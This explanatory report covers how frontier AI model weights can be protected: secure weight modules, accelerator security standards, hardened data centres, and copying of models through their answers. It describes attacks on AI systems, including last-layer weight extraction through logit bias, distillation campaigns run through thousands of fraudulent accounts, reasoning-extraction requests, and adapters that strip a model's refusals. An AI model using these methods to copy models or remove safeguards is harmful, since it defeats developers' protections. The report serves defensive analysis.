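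Anthropic already receives some outside scrutiny. It reports that third-party auditors suggested important improvements to the design of its 2025 controls. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Such reviews can test the company's reasoning about risk, but reading a report does not let reviewers watch staff copy weights.

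Outside auditors could also witness rare events, as they already do when certificate authorities create root keys. An AI company's auditor could attend some of its 40 yearly transfers without warning and observe the signing of important software. Between visits, the auditor could compare the number of drives issued with the number destroyed, and test approvers with fake requests.

However, a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it. ICANN has outside witnesses as well as auditors, so it does not depend on one firm for both roles. An AI company's auditors would be much more useful as witnesses if they could arrive unannounced and report problems to someone outside the company.

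## Could a hardware security module be built for weights?

Ceremonies and approvals still depend on people who can access readable weights. A device that ran the model but had no command for reading out its weights would remove much of that dependence. Contributors to AI safety forums sketched such a device early on as a machine-learning version of the HSM. One thought companies might also use it to run closed models on a customer's premises.

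RAND brought the idea into policy research with its 2024 recommendation. Later that year, the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, on building enforceable rules into AI chips, included a narrower measure that would require a chip to encrypt any weights it exported. Gekker and colleagues set out a fuller design in July 2026 under the name secure weight module (SWM). It is still a proposal, and they expect a complete module to be several years from production.

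### The parts of a secure weight module

The core of an SWM would be an accelerator that can run a transformer, the type of model behind most current chatbots, and do very little else. Gekker and colleagues describe these parts:

| Part | What it does | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once weight store | Holds the weights after loading | Software altering the weights |
| Separate working memory | Holds users' text, intermediate results and answers | Weights mixing with data that may leave |
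| Fixed data paths | Connect the two memories only in ways that inference needs | Copying weights into an answer |
| Restricted instruction set | Offers only the operations of inference | An intruder writing a program that exports weights |
| Integrity monitor | Checks independently that the chip is executing only valid operations | Faults and attacks that the main circuits miss |
| Tamper response | Detects intrusion and erases secrets | Opening the module to probe it |
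| Attestation | Proves that the module is genuine and correctly configured | Sending weights to a fake or altered module |

With these parts, a developer could load and run a model as follows:

1. The manufacturer certifies the module's public key. After checking the attestation, the developer sends the encrypted weights and file key, as it would for a TEE.
2. The module decrypts the weights into the weight store and closes the path for writing to it.
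3. A user's text enters the working memory. The arithmetic circuits combine it with the weights and return only the results to working memory.
4. The module releases the chosen tokens.

An ordinary GPU runs whatever program its owner supplies, and a single copy command can move data from almost any part of its memory to any other. An SWM would have no such command, and no operating system, drivers or hypervisor (the software that divides a server among several customers). A TEE depends on dozens of components like these, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. With less to examine, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that certain operations never release weights. Such a proof is probably impractical for a commercial processor with billions of transistors and a complicated internal design.

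Fixed paths do not protect the weights if users can send arbitrary numbers into the middle of the calculation. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*. If *x* has a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the result *Wx* is the first column of *W*. A user can move the 1 along to read the other columns one by one, using only permitted arithmetic. The module therefore has to keep intermediate results inside and accept only text, and even then its answers reveal something about the model.

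Literal write-once memory would have to be replaced for every new model. A more convenient design would lock the memory after loading and unlock it only after the module had erased the old weights. Engineers would then also have to verify the lock and the erasure circuit.

The module would protect the weights for only part of a model's life. Training changes the weights constantly, so it would still happen on other machines, as would most interpretability research. An attacker could therefore steal the model from a training cluster even if the modules holding the finished version were perfectly secure.

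### Why it is harder to build than an HSM

HSMs contain fairly simple cryptographic circuits. An SWM would need the equivalent of a full GPU inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and several for a large model.

Heat is one obstacle. A plug-in HSM uses perhaps 20 watts, while a data-centre accelerator can use 1,000. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

Δ*T* = *P* × *d* / (*k* × *A*)

Here *P* is the heat passing through, *d* the thickness of the layer, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. A plastic tamper-detecting membrane might be 0.3 millimetres thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If all the heat passes through a patch 10 centimetres square, the temperature difference across the membrane is 3°C for the HSM and 150°C for the accelerator, enough to ruin the accelerator chip. Engineers could spread the heat over a larger surface or carry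 it out through metal or coolant, but each pipe or metal path would need its own protection against drilling and probing.

Memory is another constraint. Gekker and colleagues propose dividing the memory on the processor chip, but a chip typically holds at most a few hundred megabytes, so storing a 1-terabyte model that way would take thousands of chips. The alternative is to use separate memory chips, as accelerators do now, and enclose them too. Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each could hold the model and leave about half a terabyte for working memory. Together they would produce about 8 kilowatts of heat.

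These chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly. The weights never need to cross the links between chips during inference, so the hardware could block such transfers. But a layer's inputs and outputs can reveal its weights, so a module that does not enclose all eight chips has to encrypt the links.

An HSM can erase a 32-byte key almost instantly, but overwriting 192 gigabytes of weights at 8 terabytes a second takes 24 milliseconds and requires power throughout. An attacker who chilled the memory and cut the power might prevent it. The module could instead keep the weights encrypted in memory and erase only the key, as an HSM does, but the accelerator would then have to decrypt weights as fast as it reads them. *SeDA* (2025), a research design for accelerators, addresses the related problem of checking whether anyone has altered the data in external memory, and does so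 with almost no loss of speed. This is encouraging, but the design is for accelerators with limited resources, and checking data is only part of what an SWM would have to do.

Sealed hardware is also hard to repair. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, an eight-chip module would have a 34% chance of at least one failure. Opening it would erase the weights, so the manufacturer would have to include spare chips or the developer would have to replace whole modules. Engineers also could not inspect a misbehaving model's memory. Gekker and colleagues suggest signed error reports and limited measurements that reveal nothing about the weights.

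### The performance target and the schedule

Gekker and colleagues give a performance loss below 10% as an example of an acceptable target. A service that now uses 80,000 accelerators would need about 89,000 to make up for a full 10% loss. The extra accelerators would be expensive, but the expense is probably tolerable for protection against state attackers.

They expect the main bottleneck to be designing the inference accelerator, with the security features costing less. This makes an SWM hard to build, because its specialised chip has to compete with the best commercial ones. If commercial accelerators doubled in speed every two years, an SWM that took four years to develop and only matched today's chips would be a quarter as fast as its competitors on release. A developer could avoid some of this delay by enclosing an existing GPU, but the GPU's large and complicated firmware would then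 be inside the module with the weights.

Leading firms have estimated that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Work started in July 2026 would therefore finish between January 2028 and July 2030. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so only the more optimistic estimates fit its schedule. The estimate also covers only the tamper resistance. The firms' engineers would still have to combine it with an accelerator and a safe interface, then test the result against skilled attackers.

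Experts ranked the SWM eighth in importance, but it was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Fourteen workshop participants scored the proposals, and seven other experts judged how difficult they would be to carry out. Cost-effectiveness combined a proposal's importance with the effort needed and the amount of work already under way. The ten proposals on the list all involve guidance, procedures, analysis or coordination, such as specifications for testing defences and better background checks. Confidential computing ranked higher than the SWM in importance but also missed the list.

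This is a reason to take the cheaper measures as well, and probably sooner. It is a weaker reason to postpone the module, because a developer that waits until it needs one will still face years of chip design. The sample was also small, and individual experts wrote the detailed case for the SWM after the ranking.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

A less ambitious route is to add the missing protections to commercial accelerators. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats each accelerator in a Weight Enclave as a security domain of its own, which must protect the weights even if an intruder controls the server around it. Its main hardware requirements are:

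- **Identity and keys:** The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent secret key, for example by burning it into tiny fuses. The chip stores its keys in a separate secure element that the server cannot read.
- **Memory isolation:** The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the server may access. It shuts the server out before decrypting anything and encrypts the data again before letting it back in.
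- **Links:** Accelerators authenticate each other directly and encrypt everything they exchange.
- **Tamper protection:** This covers the arithmetic circuits and memory wherever readable data exist, as well as the part that holds the keys.
- **Firmware:** The accelerator accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature.

The requirement for links addresses a realistic threat in shared data centres. Jain and colleagues list other customers' virtual machines, accelerators outside the model's own group, and people probing the wiring as possible routes to the weights. An attacker could use any of these routes without interrupting the service.

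Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which support confidential computing, fall short of the draft's requirements. Their memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor instead of being controlled by the accelerator. TEE.fail showed the risk of relying on such a TEE. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, which the draft requires protection against.

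Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, suggests that the first gap is fixable. It leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system and has the accelerator control its own memory. Physical protection is harder to add, for the same reasons that make an SWM difficult. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, and advises developers to approach manufacturers while a chip is still at the architecture stage. Once the design is fixed, a customer can do little except wait for the next generation.

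This route would keep more of a developer's existing software and, unlike an SWM, would allow training and interpretability research on the protected chips. However, a large amount of code would have access to the weights. The developer would have to test and sign all of it, and guard against composition attacks.

Some developers could also write security requirements into their own chips. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, OpenAI developed its first custom inference chip with the chip designer Broadcom, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. A developer with its own chip has more influence over the hardware than an ordinary Nvidia customer, but it still has to trust its partners.

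### Weights built into the chip

The start-up Taalas makes chips with a particular model's weights built into the hardware. The design is meant to make inference faster and cheaper by removing the traffic between memory and processor. It also resembles an extreme version of the write-once weight store, so it is a useful test of how much security write-once storage provides by itself.

The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes Taalas's first chip, the HC1. The chip stores the weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes when it lays down the chip's wiring. Taalas says one transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it. Ordinary rewritable memory on the same chip holds intermediate results and small adjustments. One HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and its card uses about 200 watts. Taalas expects the next generation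 to hold 20 billion per chip, so a trillion-weight model would need 125 of the current chips or 50 of the new ones.

The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that the model also runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The Next Platform reported in February that Taalas planned to run a frontier-class open model across many cards by the end of 2026. AMD announced in August that it would buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, so the technique may reach a much larger manufacturer.

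To install a new model, Taalas changes two metal layers of the chip and has TSMC make a new batch. The company estimates two months from receiving the weights to delivering working cards. It also estimates that training a model costs 100 times as much as customising the chips in reasonable volumes. By that estimate, customising the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million.

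The comparison is less favourable for small updates. Developers often improve a released model with a little further training, which might cost less than a thousandth as much as the original run, but the new version would still need a complete new set of chips. A developer that released four versions a year would replace its hardware every three months, and each version would already be two months old when it entered service.

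Some changes don't need new chips. The HC1 supports low-rank adapters, which add a small correction to a layer's result:

*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

*W* stays fixed in the silicon, while *A* and *B* are much smaller matrices in rewritable memory. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, the adapter contains 320,000 weights, or 0.3% as many. An adapter of this size is enough to change a model's style or teach it a specialised task, and a developer could use it to correct some kinds of bad behaviour. An intruder could also use an adapter to remove the model's refusals, so the chip would need to check a signature before accepting one.

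With mask ROM, an intruder on the network could not rewrite the weights, and the chip could omit any command for reading them. But mask ROM has serious disadvantages for keeping weights secret. The weights are physically present in the wiring, so a thief with a stolen chip could remove its layers, photograph them under a microscope and try to work out the stored values. This would be slow specialist work on a chip with 53 billion transistors, but well within a state's capabilities. The chip also cannot erase its wiring when it detects tampering. Encrypting the weights before storing them would not work, because each transistor multiplies by the value it stores.

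The factory is an even easier target because, unlike the maker of an SWM, it needs the weights to make the chips. Anyone with the production files for a Taalas chip has a copy of its weights. Every retired or faulty chip also permanently stores its part of the model, so the developer would have to track and destroy them all. None of this matters for Llama, whose weights are already public, but a developer with a secret model would be better protected against remote intruders and more exposed to spies in the supply chain.

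### A building that serves as the module

Enclosing a whole data centre avoids many of the problems of fitting accelerators into a sealed box. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models behind strict internal divisions and one-way links. The walls, guards and shielding replace the HSM's casing, and ordinary cooling and power equipment can operate inside.

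The one-way links are data diodes. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so software cannot send anything backwards. A model has to receive questions as well as send answers, which requires at least two diodes. A facility could handle a request in four steps:

1. An intake system receives the question and checks its format.
2. The first diode carries the question to the accelerators.
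3. The accelerators send the answer through the second diode to a separate output system.
4. The output system checks the answer and releases it.

An intruder who took over the intake system could send malicious input to the accelerators but could not get anything back over the same connection. To steal weights, they would also have to compromise the output side or hide the weights in normal answers. The output diode lets through any data sent in the permitted direction, including stolen weights, so the facility still needs to limit how much data leaves. Diodes also block the acknowledgements that computers normally exchange, so the sender cannot confirm that a message arrived and has to include enough extra data for the receiver to correct errors.

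RAND would use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, for the most important components and the protocols between the divisions. This is more realistic than proving an entire commercial accelerator correct, but the accelerators inside the facility might still contain flaws.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe five design choices for an AI data centre that has to resist a state. Comer works at RAND, and the choices are close to those in its proposal:

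- The service tolerates delays and interruptions.
- The software is fixed, and the data centre has no networking.
- Engineers design the system for one purpose.
- Staff restrict the physical materials that enter.
- As few people as possible work on site.

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited potential, and they recommend removing unnecessary functions first. For example, a data centre that never has to download updates needs no update server, so attackers have one less server to exploit. The SWM's restricted instruction set follows the same reasoning.

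These choices rule out most commercial services, which have to stay online and whose developers expect to change the software every few days. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A defence ministry that uses one model for a year to analyse its own documents could accept the restrictions.

RAND claims that developers could build these facilities now with proven technologies, which would give this route a large advantage over the SWM. It is harder to establish whether a finished facility would stop a state's best operation. RAND recommends detailed designs and prototypes as the next step, so attackers have not yet had a complete facility to test.

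A building also responds to an intruder more slowly than an SWM, which could erase its keys within a fraction of a second of detecting a drill. Guards need minutes to reach a room, and a technician who is already inside may have legitimate reasons to open a server. The facility could connect its alarms to the power supply and to the servers that hold the keys, but its designers would then have to prevent a false alarm from shutting down an emergency service.

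### Firmware, keys and chip makers

Each route puts different people in a position to expose the weights:

| Route | Who must be trusted | Repairing a flaw | Installing a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure weight module | Chip maker, firmware signers and whoever certifies the modules' keys | Signed firmware; new modules for hardware flaws | Encrypted transfer after attestation |
| Accelerators that meet the SL5 draft | The same people, plus those who approve code for the Weight Enclave | Signed firmware and newly signed programs | Encrypted transfer after attestation |
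| Weights built into the chip | Everyone with access to the production files or finished chips | Adapters for some behaviour; otherwise new chips | New chips, in about two months |
| Secure inference data centre | Builders, suppliers and on-site staff, as well as the chip maker | A new software release that staff bring in | Physical delivery under guard |

In the first two routes, a flaw in firmware that nobody can change may last as long as the hardware, but anyone who can change the firmware may be able to switch off the protections. Under the SL5 draft's rule, the manufacturer's firmware-signing key has this power over every chip of the same type, so it is effectively a root key. The key is small and rarely needed, so the manufacturer can keep it offline in an HSM and use it under M-of-N control. A government with authority over the manufacturer might still be able to compel a signature.

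A developer can reduce this risk by choosing hardware that also demands its own signature and erases the weights before any update. An update would then work like this:

1. The manufacturer signs the new firmware. The developer tests it and adds a second signature.
2. The module checks both signatures and refuses any version older than the current one, so an attacker cannot bring back a known flaw.
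3. The module erases its weights and the keys that decrypt them, then installs the firmware.
4. A small permanent circuit calculates the new firmware's hash for attestation. Once the developer's key server has approved it, the module loads the weights again.

Someone who obtained both signatures could still install malicious firmware, but the module would be empty, and they would also have to get the key server to approve the new hash. This protection disrupts service only slightly. Reloading 1 terabyte at 10 gigabits a second takes 13 minutes, so a developer with 5,000 modules could update 100 at a time and finish in about 11 hours, with 2% of the service unavailable at any moment.

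Gekker and colleagues want the key holders chosen early, because the choice has political consequences. In TEE systems, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default. An SWM could instead require, for example, any two of the manufacturer, the developer and an independent body to certify a module. This would be particularly useful if governments used SWMs to verify an international agreement on AI, which is one of the applications Gekker and colleagues suggest. A government is unlikely to accept evidence signed only by a company in a rival country.

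No arrangement of keys helps if someone alters the circuits during manufacture. The SL5 draft acknowledges that a hardware backdoor could bypass all the other protections. It requires developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them and to inspect critical components with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If 1% of the chips were altered, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if an attacker altered only eight chips in a delivery of 80,000, the chance would be about 3%, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

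The US government's Trusted Foundry programme accredits chip suppliers for sensitive work, but private companies can use it only with government cooperation. Buying from two manufacturers helps less with accelerators than with network encryption. Traffic that passes through two encryption devices in a row stays protected even if one has a backdoor, but if two kinds of accelerator each hold readable weights, a backdoor in either can expose them. The attacker would still have to get the weights out of the building, so even a developer with excellent modules would have reason to keep a physical cap on outbound data.

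## Can a model be copied through its answers even if the weights never leave?

Even if nobody could open, reprogram or read a secure weight module, users would still receive the model's answers, and a rival could collect them and train another model to give similar ones. An HSM also sends its output to strangers, but a thief gains almost nothing by collecting its signatures.

### What signatures reveal about a key

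Cryptographers define a secure signature scheme by imagining a contest between a key owner and an attacker:

1. The owner generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker picks a message and receives a genuine signature on it. The attacker can repeat this many times and study each signature before picking the next message.
3. The attacker presents a message that the owner never signed, together with a forged signature.
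4. The attacker wins if the forgery passes verification.

The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. This property is called existential unforgeability under adaptive chosen-message attack. "Existential" means that a forgery on any new message counts, even a meaningless one. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion under NIST's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024) quotes this property as a requirement for new signature schemes.

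The definition also covers theft of the key, because anyone who worked out the private key could sign a new message and win. An HSM can therefore sign for years, even for an intruder who chooses the messages, without making its key easier to find.

### Flawed commands and failed assumptions

This guarantee covers only the signing operation, and most HSMs accept many other commands. Some banking HSMs checked a customer's PIN using a conversion table that the bank's computer sent with each request, and returned only whether the PIN was correct. In 2003, Mike Bond and Piotr Zieliński showed that a dishonest programmer could find a four-digit PIN in about 15 requests on average by varying the table, compared with about 5,000 by guessing.

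In the same year, Jolyon Clulow described a way to extract keys. In PKCS #11, a common standard for HSM commands, one command exports a key encrypted under a second key, and another decrypts data with the second key. If the owner allows the second key to be used for both, an intruder can export a valuable key and have the module decrypt it as if it were ordinary data. Both commands work as designed, and the owner can prevent the problem by limiting each key to one purpose.

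The mathematics can also fail, because every practical signature scheme relies on an unproved assumption that some problem is too hard to solve. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, relied on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) prompted discussion of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions".

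Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher's guidance. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited in two years of expert review. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

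An HSM could not have protected a HAWK key from this attack. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that recovering the secret key is the same task as solving the lattice puzzle, so an attacker can work from the public key without access to the HSM. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no owner had to replace a key. If a similar attack broke a scheme in use, key owners could still move to another algorithm, as ICANN plans to do for the DNS root.

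### Why answers reveal more

Unlike a signature, which is valuable because only one key could have made it, a correct answer is equally valuable no matter which model produces it. A rival therefore does not need the original weights if another model gives good enough answers.

Each answer also helps the rival build that model. Distillation uses the same kind of training as before, except that a stronger model, the teacher, has written the text. For a question *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the student's loss is

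*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. Lowering *L* makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. If the service also publishes the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, the student can also learn how likely the teacher was to produce each alternative.

No useful interface can remove this leak completely, because the answers that customers pay for can also be used to train a copy. Gekker and colleagues note that decades of cryptographic research made HSM operations provably safe, and that no equivalent work exists for inference.

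How much a rival can copy depends on what counts as a copy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes accuracy from fidelity. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some range of tasks, while a faithful copy gives nearly the same output for every possible input. Recovering the weights would produce a faithful copy, but distillation usually aims for accuracy.

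### Recovering part of the weights

Carlini and colleagues recovered real weights from commercial models through their public interfaces. The attack exploited a bottleneck in the last layer of a language model. The earlier layers summarise the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, *g*. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

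*z* = *Wg*

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* is usually a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently. For example, a toy model with three tokens and *h* = 2 might give the scores (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (4, 1, 5) for three prompts. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so an outsider can tell that all three are computed from only two numbers. With more than *h* sets of scores from a real model, an outsider can use standard linear algebra to find *h* and then *W*, although only in the form *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

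The services did not publish all the scores. However, some let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. By combining the two features over many requests, the researchers could reconstruct the full set. OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models and confirmed the results:

| Model | Value of *h* | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of recovering the last layer |
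|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To keep the weights secure, the researchers did not extract the last layers of the final three models. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

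This was the first precise information anyone had extracted from a deployed language model in this way, but it covered only a small part of the model. In a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and *h* = 10,000, the last layer would hold a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because the functions between layers are not linear and an outsider can send only tokens, not arbitrary numbers. Much of the research since has concerned distillation, which avoids these obstacles because the student model learns its own weights.

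### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers allegedly used proxy services that resell it. Further accusations against Alibaba followed in June and in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity up to August:

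| Developer | Period or date of the accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba, first count | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, later count | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals cannot simply be added. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), a French news report, gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges for the five campaigns Anthropic described in September.

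The campaigns concentrated on Claude's most valuable abilities, such as coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, that is about 35,000 tokens a second, or 3.5% of the output of a service that produces a million tokens a second. An outbound data cap high enough for ordinary customers would not have stopped it.

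The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in September. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from several American developers' models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, who called the Alibaba accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. He pointed out that distillation is a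 common technique. Anthropic accepts that it is common, and the dispute is mainly about permission and the use of false accounts. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

### How close the copies come

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the US think tank SCSP, compares models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 158. The US agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but the five-point gap does not necessarily show how well distillation works.

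The comparison cannot support that conclusion. Moonshot also has its own engineers, data and training methods, and nobody outside the company knows how Kimi K3 would have scored without Claude's answers. SCSP itself warns that benchmarks cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from the effects of distillation. A fair test would require training the same model twice, once with the collected answers and once without them.

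Anthropic reports that its own research on distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the collected answers contain little about those subjects, which makes blocking questions about a dangerous ability a less effective way to protect it. The original model's safeguards do not transfer to the distilled model. These findings are more relevant than the index scores, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject and gives no figures for the gains.

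Distillation still gives a rival less than stolen weights would. At 1,000 tokens each, 151 million answers come to about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the seven trillion used to train the small Qwen2 model. A distiller therefore needs a capable model to start from, and the chips and staff to train it further. The distilled model may match the original on common tasks but differ on unusual ones. A thief with the weights gets every ability at once, including any the developer had hidden from customers.

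### Less detail and hidden reasoning

Gekker and colleagues suggest that a secure weight module should give out less information, starting with returning only the most likely tokens, without probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This directly obstructs attacks like the one on OpenAI's last layers. Carlini and colleagues found their attack was ten times cheaper when a customer could use both probabilities and logit bias, so a service could offer either feature but not both in the same request.

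Some honest customers would lose useful features, since programmers use logit bias to make a model answer in a fixed format and probabilities to judge how confident it is. The change is probably worth making for a highly sensitive model, as most people need only the text. But it does little against distillation, because plain text is enough to train a student model. Some scores could also still leak. The researchers could reconstruct them without seeing probabilities, with about four requests per score, as long as they could use logit bias.

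The second step is to hide the model's reasoning, which is particularly useful for training a student model because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign specifically targeted Claude's reasoning.

Customers also use the reasoning to check for mistakes, and the simplest way to withhold it can make the answers worse. *DistillGuard* (2026) measured the effect of nine defences on the open model Qwen3-14B and found that removing the model's reasoning cut its accuracy in mathematics from 78.4% to 12.6%. A secure weight module could avoid much of this loss by letting the model reason privately and releasing a complete final answer.

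Hiding a model's separate reasoning record doesn't stop the model from explaining its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic describes a developer that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Blocking every request for the model's reasoning would also block students who ask how to solve a problem and programmers who want to know why the model changed their code.

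### Noise and altered answers

Adding random noise to a model's scores makes them less useful for recovering weights. However, if an attacker can measure the same score *n* times with fresh noise, averaging reduces the typical error from *σ* to

*σ* / √*n*

With 10,000 measurements, the error falls to a hundredth of its original size. Stronger noise protects the scores for longer but makes the model choose worse tokens.

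Gekker and colleagues suggest drawing on differential privacy, a method for limiting how much an output reveals about secret data. For two versions of the secret, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one small item, it requires every possible set of outputs *O* to satisfy

Pr(*O* | *D*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr(*O* | *D′*)

A small *ε* means that both versions behave almost identically, so an observer learns little about the item. If an attacker asks *q* questions, the simplest way to calculate the combined guarantee is to replace *ε* with *qε*. At *ε* = 0.01, the guarantee is strong for one question, but after 1,000 questions it allows the two versions' probabilities of giving the same answers to differ by a factor of up to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. More careful calculations give tighter limits, but a distillation campaign involves millions of questions.

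Differential privacy also works better for protecting individual weights than for preventing imitation. To hide the difference between a strong model and a weak one, the module would have to make the strong model answer almost like the weak one, so customers would get little benefit from the strong model.

Other researchers alter the text so that it remains useful to people but is bad training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) aims to lower the student's accuracy a lot and the teacher's only a little. Early methods often lowered the teacher's accuracy too much. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives examples of altered reasoning that repeated nonsense words or suddenly changed the subject. It reports that its own method makes distillation less effective while keeping the reasoning coherent.

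A determined distiller may adapt to such a method. The US agencies say that Chinese companies already use quality checks to detect defensive changes, and could discard suspicious answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) says that researchers have no shared description of what the attacker knows and can do, so their results are hard to compare. None of the nine defences in *DistillGuard* combined strong protection with little harm to users. One of them, automatic paraphrasing, introduced errors into code even when instructed to keep it correct.

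The US agencies nevertheless recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. Most customers would be unaffected, but when distillers are rare, the suspected accounts are often honest. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. About 92% of the people receiving altered answers would be honest customers, and they would not know that the answers were unreliable. For a customer who uses the model in medicine or engineering, relying on an altered answer could be much worse than being refused one.

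Damaging honest work hurts a developer even when the damage is open or accidental. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported in June that the company had reversed a policy after criticism that it damaged researchers' work.

### Monitoring the questions

A developer can instead look for suspicious patterns across many requests. One question about data analysis is normal, but tens of thousands of close variations of it from hundreds of accounts probably come from a distiller. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to find such patterns, shares evidence with other companies and has tightened identity checks on the types of account that distillers most often exploited.

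Monitoring has the advantage of not making answers worse for everyone, but it still burdens honest customers. The developer has to keep and examine their questions, which may contain medical or commercial secrets, and some customers will face identity checks or lose their accounts by mistake. A company that chose a secure weight module partly for privacy might object to storing its questions outside the module. But a monitor inside one module would miss a copying campaign spread over thousands, so somebody has to combine the records.

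Distillers can also make each account look fairly ordinary. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 each, which a busy company running automated coding tools might also reach. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

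Distillation is hardest to detect when the questions come from real people. According to Anthropic, proxy operators often save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them, and some developers sent their own users' questions to Claude without telling those users. These questions vary as much as normal traffic because real users wrote them. The model's developer may be able to identify the proxy, but the questions will contain little evidence that anyone intends to train a model on the answers.

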